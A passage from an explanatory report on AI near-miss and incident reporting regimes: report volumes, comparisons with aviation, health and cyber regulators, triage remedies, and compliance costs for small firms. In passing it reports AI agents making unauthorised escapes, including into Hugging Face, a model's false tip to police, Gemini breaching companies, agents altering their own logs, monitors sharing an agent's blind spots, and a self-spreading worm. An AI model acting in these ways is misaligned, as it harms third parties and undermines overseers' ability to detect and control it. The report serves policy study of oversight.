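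Averages can also mislead, because AI near misses tend to come in bursts. An agency that receives 90 reports a week and can read 100 normally keeps up. But if one flawed relay produces 1,000 extra, near-identical reports, the agency can reduce that backlog by only ten reports a week, so clearing it takes almost two years.

### Reporting everything, or nothing

A company that fears a penalty for staying silent may report every event it can. If its lawyers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that omitting an event would bring the full $2 million penalty in Moran's bill, it makes sense for the company to spend up to $2,000 on reporting that event, however trivial. The bill's safe harbour may make reports franker, but it could also lead to far more of them.

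The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and gave organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator, said that its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week, and that in roughly a third of them the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not need to be reported. He also said that some organisations were over-reporting, to be transparent or because they thought they had to report everything. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations should have to report a breach to regulators only if it was likely to pose a high risk.

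Pilots have a similar motive, since a report to NASA can spare them a penalty. The FAA warns that some may file to reduce their culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common. It also warns that NASA generally doesn't investigate or verify the reports.

Other companies will use a vague test as a reason to report nothing, as the car manufacturers did when they denied that their defects concerned safety. They may also keep the relevant records under another name. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the words "harm" and "incident".

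The same badly worded rule might lead one developer to file thousands of trivial reports and another to file none, and the regulator could not tell which had the weaker safeguards.

### How other reporting systems cope

ASRS, NASA's aviation reporting system, shows how a small staff can manage a large intake. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 2023 it received 106,087, an average of 408 every working day. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and choose which ones to analyse further. NASA merges reports about the same event into one record.

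According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month by April 2026. It had received over 2.3 million in total and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

InvestigateWest, an American news organisation, reported some years ago that NASA fully processed only 20% of reports. Full processing meant contacting the author, writing a summary and putting it in the public database. About ten part-time experts reviewed the reports. The reporting system's director at the time, Linda Connell, said its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records.

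Later figures suggest a smaller share. In March 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Keller and Hooey, 2021) gave totals of over 1.78 million reports received and over 212,800 in the public database, or about 12%. The database held 6,428 reports for events in 2019, according to *Project AVIAN-S* by Hinson, Bynum and colleagues, compared with 107,879 received that year, or about 6%. These percentages understate the share of reports NASA analysed, because one public record can combine several reports, and NASA asks both pilots to file if two were involved. Still, most reports probably get only a quick expert reading and a broad category.

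English hospitals produce many more reports. Staff and others recorded 855,535 events on the national system between October and December 2025, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Most were safety incidents, but the total also includes risks and examples of good care. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) confirms that the health service still counts near misses as incidents.

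A national team reviews around 32,000 records a year, according to NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*. That would be about one record in 107 at the late-2025 reporting rate. The comparison is rough because the page is undated and still names a system that closed in 2024, but the team clearly reads a very small share. Hospitals also look into their own events, so their staff may have read records that the national team never opens.

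The US Food and Drug Administration says it receives more than two million reports a year of suspected deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the agency's central database because the law requires them to. Mandatory rules can clearly make companies file reports, but the total does not measure how carefully anyone reads them.

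The fear of too many reports has also delayed a cybersecurity rule that doesn't cover near misses. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 and left the details to the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA's proposal of April 2024 would give organisations 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that the rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). In the proposal, CISA forecast about 210,000 reports up to 2033, which is less than one per organisation.

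Critics expected many more reports. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, records their concern that the definition would flood the agency with reports of low-impact events. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The public won't know whether the agency has narrowed the definition until it publishes the rule.

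### The AI reports that exist so far

The AI Incident Database ran into the volume problem while it was still small. Two years after its launch, it had more than 300 incidents, drawn from over 2,000 reports, mostly in the press. It also had a backlog of submissions that described real dangers but did not meet its criteria. In response, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three categories:

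- An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. This includes near misses, so it is broader than the usual meaning.
- An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. This is close to a hazard.
- A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database.

They illustrate the scheme with facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had at least nine reports about these systems, but its editors had not accepted them as an incident because they knew of no case in which a system had misidentified a Palestinian. Under the scheme, editors could add the reports to the database immediately as an issue. If such a case later emerged, it would be an incident, and each later misidentification by the same system would be a variant, so editors would not have to research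 every one from the beginning.

McGregor and colleagues also see a use for the lower category if governments start to punish companies for failing to report. A company could disclose an event at once, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and leave its classification until later. This might help with both kinds of bad reporting, since a company unsure whether an event qualifies could report it in the lower category.

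By September 2023 the database had 2,813 reports of 547 incidents, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). That is about five reports per incident, mostly because several news stories covered the same event. Variants cover a different kind of repetition, in which one cause produces many events.

Neither California nor the EU's AI Office appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California's first annual summary is not due until 2027. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing such reports at scale "does not yet exist".

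Mitiga's co-founder, who also criticised the federal Key Practices, gives an unofficial count of the 2026 escapes in TechRadar. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, but his own count is "most likely over 80". He says about half of the cases reached an outside party. Mitiga is a vendor, and he does not list the 80 events or explain how he decided what counted as a separate event.

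But if he is right, the developers together had less than one such event per working day. A handful of people could read every report and investigate some of the events. The number of reports would become unmanageable only if a law also covered attempts that safeguards stopped.

### What each remedy would lose

Grouping repeats is the most obvious remedy, and probably the most useful. If 700 agents use the same flaw, the developer files one report with a count of 700. CISA's updated form could make grouping easier in cybersecurity. Organisations use it to describe attack techniques in standard terms, which helps staff see when different reports are about the same attack.

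Repeats can contain new information, though. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that others had filed. With AI agents, the bigger danger is that grouping reports hides a change. An analyst might have filed the successful escapes at OpenAI in late May as variants of the failed attempt on 8 May. A grouping rule should therefore require a new report whenever an attempt gets past a safeguard that had stopped the earlier ones.

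Periodic summaries, which Arnold and Llerena suggest for less urgent events, reduce the number of documents and show trends, but they delay reporting. A summary of OpenAI's near misses from April to June would probably have reached a regulator in July, when agents were already getting into Hugging Face. Summaries also leave out the odd details that make an investigator suspicious. A regulator can recover those details only if it can request the underlying records and the developer has kept them.

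With sampling, reviewers read a random selection of reports and use it to estimate what the rest contain. This works well for common events but badly for rare ones, and the events that most need attention have often happened only once. An agency that reads one report in 50 has a 2% chance of seeing such an event. Its chance of seeing at least one of ten similar events is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), rising to 87% for 100 similar events.

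Sampling is better suited to checking what someone else has discarded. Suppose the developer in the example discards 5,000 flags as false alarms, and an outsider reads a random 299 of them without finding a real near miss. By the calculation used earlier for replays, the true rate is probably below 1%, so the discarded flags could still include up to about 50 real near misses. That is a lot compared with the 90 the developer reported. The check puts a limit on how many the developer could have missed, but the outsider would have to read more flags to lower it.

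A regulator could also sort events into severity tiers and read the worst first. NHS England does this by degree of harm. AI near misses by definition caused no harm, so they would all fall in the lowest tier. Ranking them by the harm they could have caused requires an estimate like the one for the blocked connection, which was uncertain by a factor of about 50. Ranking them by how many safeguards failed would be easier, because the logs can usually show that. But a new technique stopped by the first safeguard would then rank lowest.

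Existing systems deal with this by making exceptions. The English review team reads everything that patients and the public send in, whether or not it involved harm. NASA picks topics, and in 2021 it was giving the full analysis to every report about drones, hazardous materials or COVID-19 (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*). An AI regulator could also pick topics, such as attempts by an agent to alter its own logs. A topic list has to change often, since it covers only dangers that somebody has already noticed.

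McGregor suggests that governments start by collecting only AI security incidents, because they already know how to handle security reports. This would limit the number of reports at first, but it might also exclude the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no security breach.

Automated triage could reduce staff reading the most. Suppose a second program reviews the 5,090 flags and passes on 90% of the real near misses and 2% of the false alarms. Staff then have 181 flags to read, of which 81, or 45%, are real. The second program also discards nine real near misses, which brings the total missed to 19 out of 100.

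This calculation assumes that the second program makes different mistakes from the first. That may not hold, since some of Anthropic's monitors made the same mistake as the agent in the Mythos 5 incident. If the second program shares the first one's blind spots, the undetected near misses will be mostly of one kind, and nobody will see any of that kind.

Other industries are trying automation too. Hinson and colleagues trained a language model to identify human errors in reports, using over 50,000 rows of hand-labelled aviation data. Its results can be only as consistent as the labels, and NASA's *Classification of Aeronautics System Health and Safety Documents* notes that experts often disagree about how to classify such reports. The English health service plans to trial a system that scans hospital data and staff reports for signs of danger, according to Government Technology's *NHS to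 use AI to flag safety issues*, but the announcement gives no results. For now, it seems safer to use a program to sort reports for people to read than to let it delete any.

Combining these remedies could keep a regulator's workload small. Suppose the developer's staff check all 5,090 flags and confirm the 90 real near misses, 75 of which have the same cause. With one report covering those 75 and one for each of the others, the developer would file 16 reports a month, or about four a week. The agency with five reviewers could then handle about 27 developers of that size. The developer would do most of the work, including checking about 5,000 false alarms a month. It would also have an incentive to dismiss difficult cases as false alarms, so the regulator would still need to sample the flags the developer had discarded.

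## What near-miss reporting costs smaller organisations

In the last example, the regulator received only 16 reports a month from a developer because the developer's staff had already checked about 5,000 flags. A company with 2,000 employees can hire people to do that, but a company with 20 has to take staff off other work and may not employ anyone who knows how to do it.

### Who the smaller organisations are

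Many start-ups adapt a model that someone else trained, for example to manage appointments at a clinic. Outside evaluators, such as Trajectory Labs, test models for other organisations. These evaluators try to provoke bad behaviour, so one with a dozen staff could easily have more near misses in a month than a bank has in a year. University groups funded by research grants run similar tests.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, publish models and agent software that other people run on their own computers. The maintainers may never hear about a near miss, and a duty to log events would be hard to apply to them because they have no access to the logs.

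The largest group is probably firms that only deploy agents. Mitiga's co-founder writes in TechRadar that tens of thousands of enterprises use what a handful of frontier laboratories build.

### What the money pays for

Some costs arise before anything has happened. A firm needs software that logs what its agents do, storage for the logs, legal advice on what counts as a near miss, and somebody trained to recognise one. Then it pays for screening, in which a person looks at each suspicious event and decides whether to report it. In serious cases, it also pays for a counterfactual analysis. The yearly total is:

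total cost = F + (n × s) + (m × a)

F is the fixed cost, n is the number of events screened, s is the cost of screening one, m is the number of full analyses and a is the cost of each.

One starting point is CISA's (2024) estimate of what its proposed rule on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure would cost. An organisation would spend 13 hours of a lawyer's or manager's time learning the rule, at a cost of $1,587. A report would take three hours, or about $260 at CISA's average rate of $86.29 an hour, and a later update would take 7.5 hours. Record-keeping would take another six hours. Storing the four terabytes of data that an average incident generates would cost $1,000 a year for two years.

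According to the trade publication MSSP Alert, CISA estimated that an organisation with one incident would face total costs of $4,139.60. Learning the rule and storing the data account for almost $3,600 of that. CISA expected 73% of industry's costs over ten years to come from reading the rule and related guidance, and only about 5% from filling in reports.

CISA estimates that a first report takes three hours, and explains the figure in a separate filing on its general incident form. In tests, people took 45 to 90 minutes to complete the form. CISA settled on an hour, half of it for details of the incident. It then assumed four hours of preparation for every hour spent on those details, which adds two hours. The tests give some support for the hour on the form but none for the preparation time. The filing's table also has the wrong total for 26,000 first reports at three hours each, 52,000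 hours instead of 78,000.

Neither estimate includes a separate cost for a full investigation. NAFCU's *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting*, from an association of credit unions, asks how long a preliminary forensic assessment takes and whether 72 hours is realistic. One of the few public figures for AI comes from METR, whose work on the Hugging Face breach took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of free computing credit. The breach involved about 700 agents, so most near misses would cost far less to analyse, but a start-up could not afford even a tenth of that amount for each one.

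### A 20-person firm and a 2,000-person firm

The table compares the first-year costs of a start-up that sells an adapted model with those of a large developer. The inputs are invented except where the last column lists CISA.

| Cost | 20 people | 2,000 people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule | $1,600 | $1,600 | CISA's 13 hours |
| Storage | $1,000 | $50,000 | CISA's yearly price; the developer keeps 50 times as much data |
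| Logging software | $8,000 | $200,000 | Invented |
| Legal advice | $10,000 | $50,000 | Invented |
| Trained staff | $40,000 | $320,000 | A quarter of a post; two posts |
| **Fixed cost** | **$60,600** | **$621,600** | |
| Screening | $4,300 | $430,000 | 100 and 10,000 events, at half an hour each and CISA's hourly rate |
| Full analyses | $20,000 | $138,000 | One by a consultant; 20 by the developer's staff; 80 hours each |
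| **Total** | **$84,900** | **$1,189,600** | |
| **Per employee** | **$4,245** | **$595** | |

The developer pays 14 times as much as the start-up but has 100 times as many employees, so the start-up pays about seven times as much per employee. The main reason is the fixed cost, which makes up 71% of the start-up's total and 52% of the developer's. The start-up also pays more for each analysis because it has to hire a consultant at $250 an hour.

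If a broader definition meant the start-up had to screen 2,000 events instead of 100, screening would cost $86,000 and the firm's total cost would almost double, to $166,600. The table leaves out the cost of filling in the form, but ten reports at three hours each would add only about $2,600. A small firm therefore has as much reason to care about its monitor's false alarms as about the length of the form.

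The start-up's total is about 20 times CISA's figure, mostly because CISA's estimate covers neither a trained person nor a full analysis. CISA also assumed that organisations already keep their data for a time, so it counted only the cost of the extra two years. According to MSSP Alert, CISA found on that basis that the cost was 1% of revenue or less in 99.2% of the 264 industry categories with revenue data. If the start-up in the example earned $3 million a year, near-miss reporting would cost 2.8% of its revenue.

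It is hard to say how accurate any of this is. There seem to be no published figures for what AI companies of any size spend on near-miss reporting, and CISA's figures are forecasts for a rule not yet in force. CISA warned of "a great deal of uncertainty" in these forecasts and put industry's costs over ten years at $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion.

For AI, the biggest unknowns are how many events a small firm would have to screen and how many hours each analysis would take. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that agencies test their reporting tools before requiring anyone to use them. If the small firms in such a trial recorded their hours, regulators would have better figures than those in this table.

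### When the provider holds half the evidence

Suppose the start-up's appointment agent uses a large developer's model over the internet. The agent tries to email a list of patients to an outside address, but the clinic's mail filter blocks the message.

The start-up and the clinic can see the attempt and the blocked email. The model's provider has the weights, the alerts from its own monitors, and any model reasoning it doesn't show to customers. It may also know that ten other customers have reported the same thing.

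Neither the start-up nor the provider can complete an event tree alone. The start-up might work out from the clinic's records that the filter misses one such message in 50. The provider might replay the task and find that the model tries to send the list in one run in 1,000. Together these invented figures give a 1 in 50,000 chance of a leak in each run. The start-up can repeat the task with the live model, but it can't restore the version that made the attempt if the provider has since replaced it.

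The evidence from the Hugging Face breach was likewise split between two much larger companies. Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's, but Hugging Face had a security team that could investigate in the meantime, which a small clinic probably would not have.

Firms may also delete their half of the evidence before they know they need it. Mitiga's co-founder says that companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of its health portal. A 90-day log would still have held the evidence in both cases, but only for another 18 and six days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time a 90-day log would no longer have covered the breaches. At CISA's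 prices, a small firm could probably afford to keep its logs for a year, but it would have to know in advance which ones to keep.

The EU's AI Act partly deals with this. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that an organisation that deploys a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. For many high-risk systems, these duties apply from December 2027. The blocked email would not trigger either duty, because nothing serious happened.

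Below that threshold, a firm depends on its contract with the provider. Seghir and van den Broek, of the consultancy RSM Netherlands, write that contracts under the EU rules must now cover log-sharing rights, notification deadlines and cooperation on incident reports. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop also wanted audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. A hospital group might obtain such terms, but a firm of 20 usually has to accept the provider's standard contract. Such a firm would gain more from a law requiring providers to answer its questions.

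The problem is different for a model with open weights, which anyone can download. If the start-up runs one on its own servers, it has both the weights and the logs and can replay the event as often as it likes. But the original developer can't see that anything happened, so only the start-up can report the near miss.

### What existing relief leaves uncovered

California and New York reserve some duties for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But California requires anyone who trains a model above its computing threshold to report incidents, whatever their revenue. New York appears to do the same, judging by a summary from the law firm Davis Polk, although the enforcement powers described there are mostly aimed at large developers.

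The computing threshold excludes most small firms. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* approves of New York's combination of revenue and computing thresholds because it avoids "sweeping up smaller developers or enterprise AI users". The appointment start-up would therefore have no obligations under the New York law, whatever its agent did. The law also exempts universities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

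A revenue test on its own would let some powerful developers avoid reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of a laboratory with ample investor funding and no revenue, which could have trained frontier models under an earlier federal draft without having to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum revenue for its basic duties, so the laboratory would have to report incidents from the day it crossed the computing threshold.

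The EU sets lower maximum fines for small firms but does not exempt them from reporting. Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies and whichever is higher for larger ones. A provider with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €60,000 for failing to report, instead of €15 million. The deadlines are the same for everyone, so a five-person maker of medical software still has 15 days to report a serious incident.

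NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, goes further by making near-miss notices voluntary, so a small firm loses nothing by not sending one. Article 30 lets any organisation send a notice, even if the rest of the directive doesn't apply to it, and doing so can't create obligations it wouldn't otherwise have had. But authorities may deal with mandatory notices first, and the directive covers only near misses that threaten data or services, so it would not cover a false tip to the police.

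American cyber regulators have found it hard to write an exemption for small firms. The Congressional Research Service says CISA's proposed rule generally exempts small businesses, "with exceptions", but those exceptions are wide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) explains that the proposal covers an organisation in a critical sector if it exceeds the small-business limits or meets a test specific to its sector. Those tests can bring in a small water company, for example. CISA estimates that all covered organisations would pay roughly $1 billion over ten years, with about $101 million coming from organisations in the size category and the rest from those covered by the sector tests.

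### Whether small organisations carry small risks

Matias and Zhang dispute the assumption that would justify these exemptions, which is that small organisations create little risk. In an October 2026 memo responding to New York's rules, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, they argue that computing thresholds can't account for agents, because the danger also depends on how much an agent does by itself, where people use it and which tools it controls. On their view, a five-person company whose agent can make payments deserves more attention than a large one whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours.

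Their main example is from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from one computer to the next. Matias and Zhang consider the demonstration more concerning than the Hugging Face breach. They add that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Most of those could act for themselves, for instance by browsing the web or controlling a computer.

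The memo's argument that revenue is a poor measure of risk is persuasive. An open model is no safer when a company with no income downloads it. But the worm was a research demonstration, and a count of downloads doesn't show how many agents came close to causing harm. The escapes that investigators have documented in most detail came from frontier developers, whose newest models are more capable than anything a start-up can download. Few small firms have searched their records as those developers did, so the lack of known cases among small firms is weak evidence that they are safe.

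The criteria Matias and Zhang prefer would also cost more to apply. A firm knows its revenue, but it might need advice to decide how autonomous its agent is. CISA expected nearly 13 million organisations to spend about 17 minutes each working out that its cyber rule did not apply to them. That time would cost $432 million, or 30% of the rule's total cost to industry. An AI rule that covered everyone who uses an agent could have the same problem unless it named a few obvious triggers, such as an agent's ability to spend money or run code on other people's computers.

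### Who else could do the work

Small organisations could report without paying for everything in the table themselves. Matias and Zhang want public infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting. They also say the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

A shared body could provide the trained person and the legal advice that each small firm would otherwise pay for. CSET has proposed a federated reporting framework, in which separate organisations would use common standards. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a centre to share information about AI threats across critical infrastructure, according to ML Strategies' *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026). Under a proposal in Independent Australia, the country's AI Safety Institute could run a near-miss register and existing regulators could set the thresholds for their own industries. A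 clinic's supplier could then follow rules written by a regulator it already deals with.

Short forms would also help, though perhaps less than people expect, because filling in the form is a small part of the work. New York requires only the same four items as California in a critical safety incident report, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A small deployer could supply all four without knowing why the model misbehaved. For near misses, the regulator could decide whether an event qualifies instead of asking the deployer to explain why it does.

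Forms also tend to grow. When a commenter complained that CISA's general form was too long, the agency cut a question about breaches of law and policy and let organisations group similar systems together. In the same revision, it took another commenter's suggestion to add a question about how well prepared the organisation had been.

The deadline may matter more than the form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the governor's memo, which starts the 72-hour reporting period when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A small firm with nobody on duty at weekends can meet this deadline far more easily than one that starts with the event. But the firm can also delay the determination, so a rule for small organisations would probably need an outer limit too.

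If someone else did the analysis, the start-up in the example would save $20,000. When the provider runs the model, it is the natural choice because it can replay the event and compare it with reports from other customers, but it also has a reason to blame the customer's settings. The receiving agency would be more neutral and is the only realistic choice for many open models, but each analysis would add to its backlog. It would be reasonable for the small firm to preserve its logs and send a short report, the provider to supply its half of the evidence by a fixed date, and the agency to analyse the few cases that are serious or disputed.

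If the start-up also joined a shared body for $10,000 a year, and this replaced its part-time specialist and legal advice, its costs would fall from $84,900 to $24,900, or $1,245 per employee. That is still about twice what the large developer pays per employee, and much of it would go on logging and screening, which the start-up would have to do itself.
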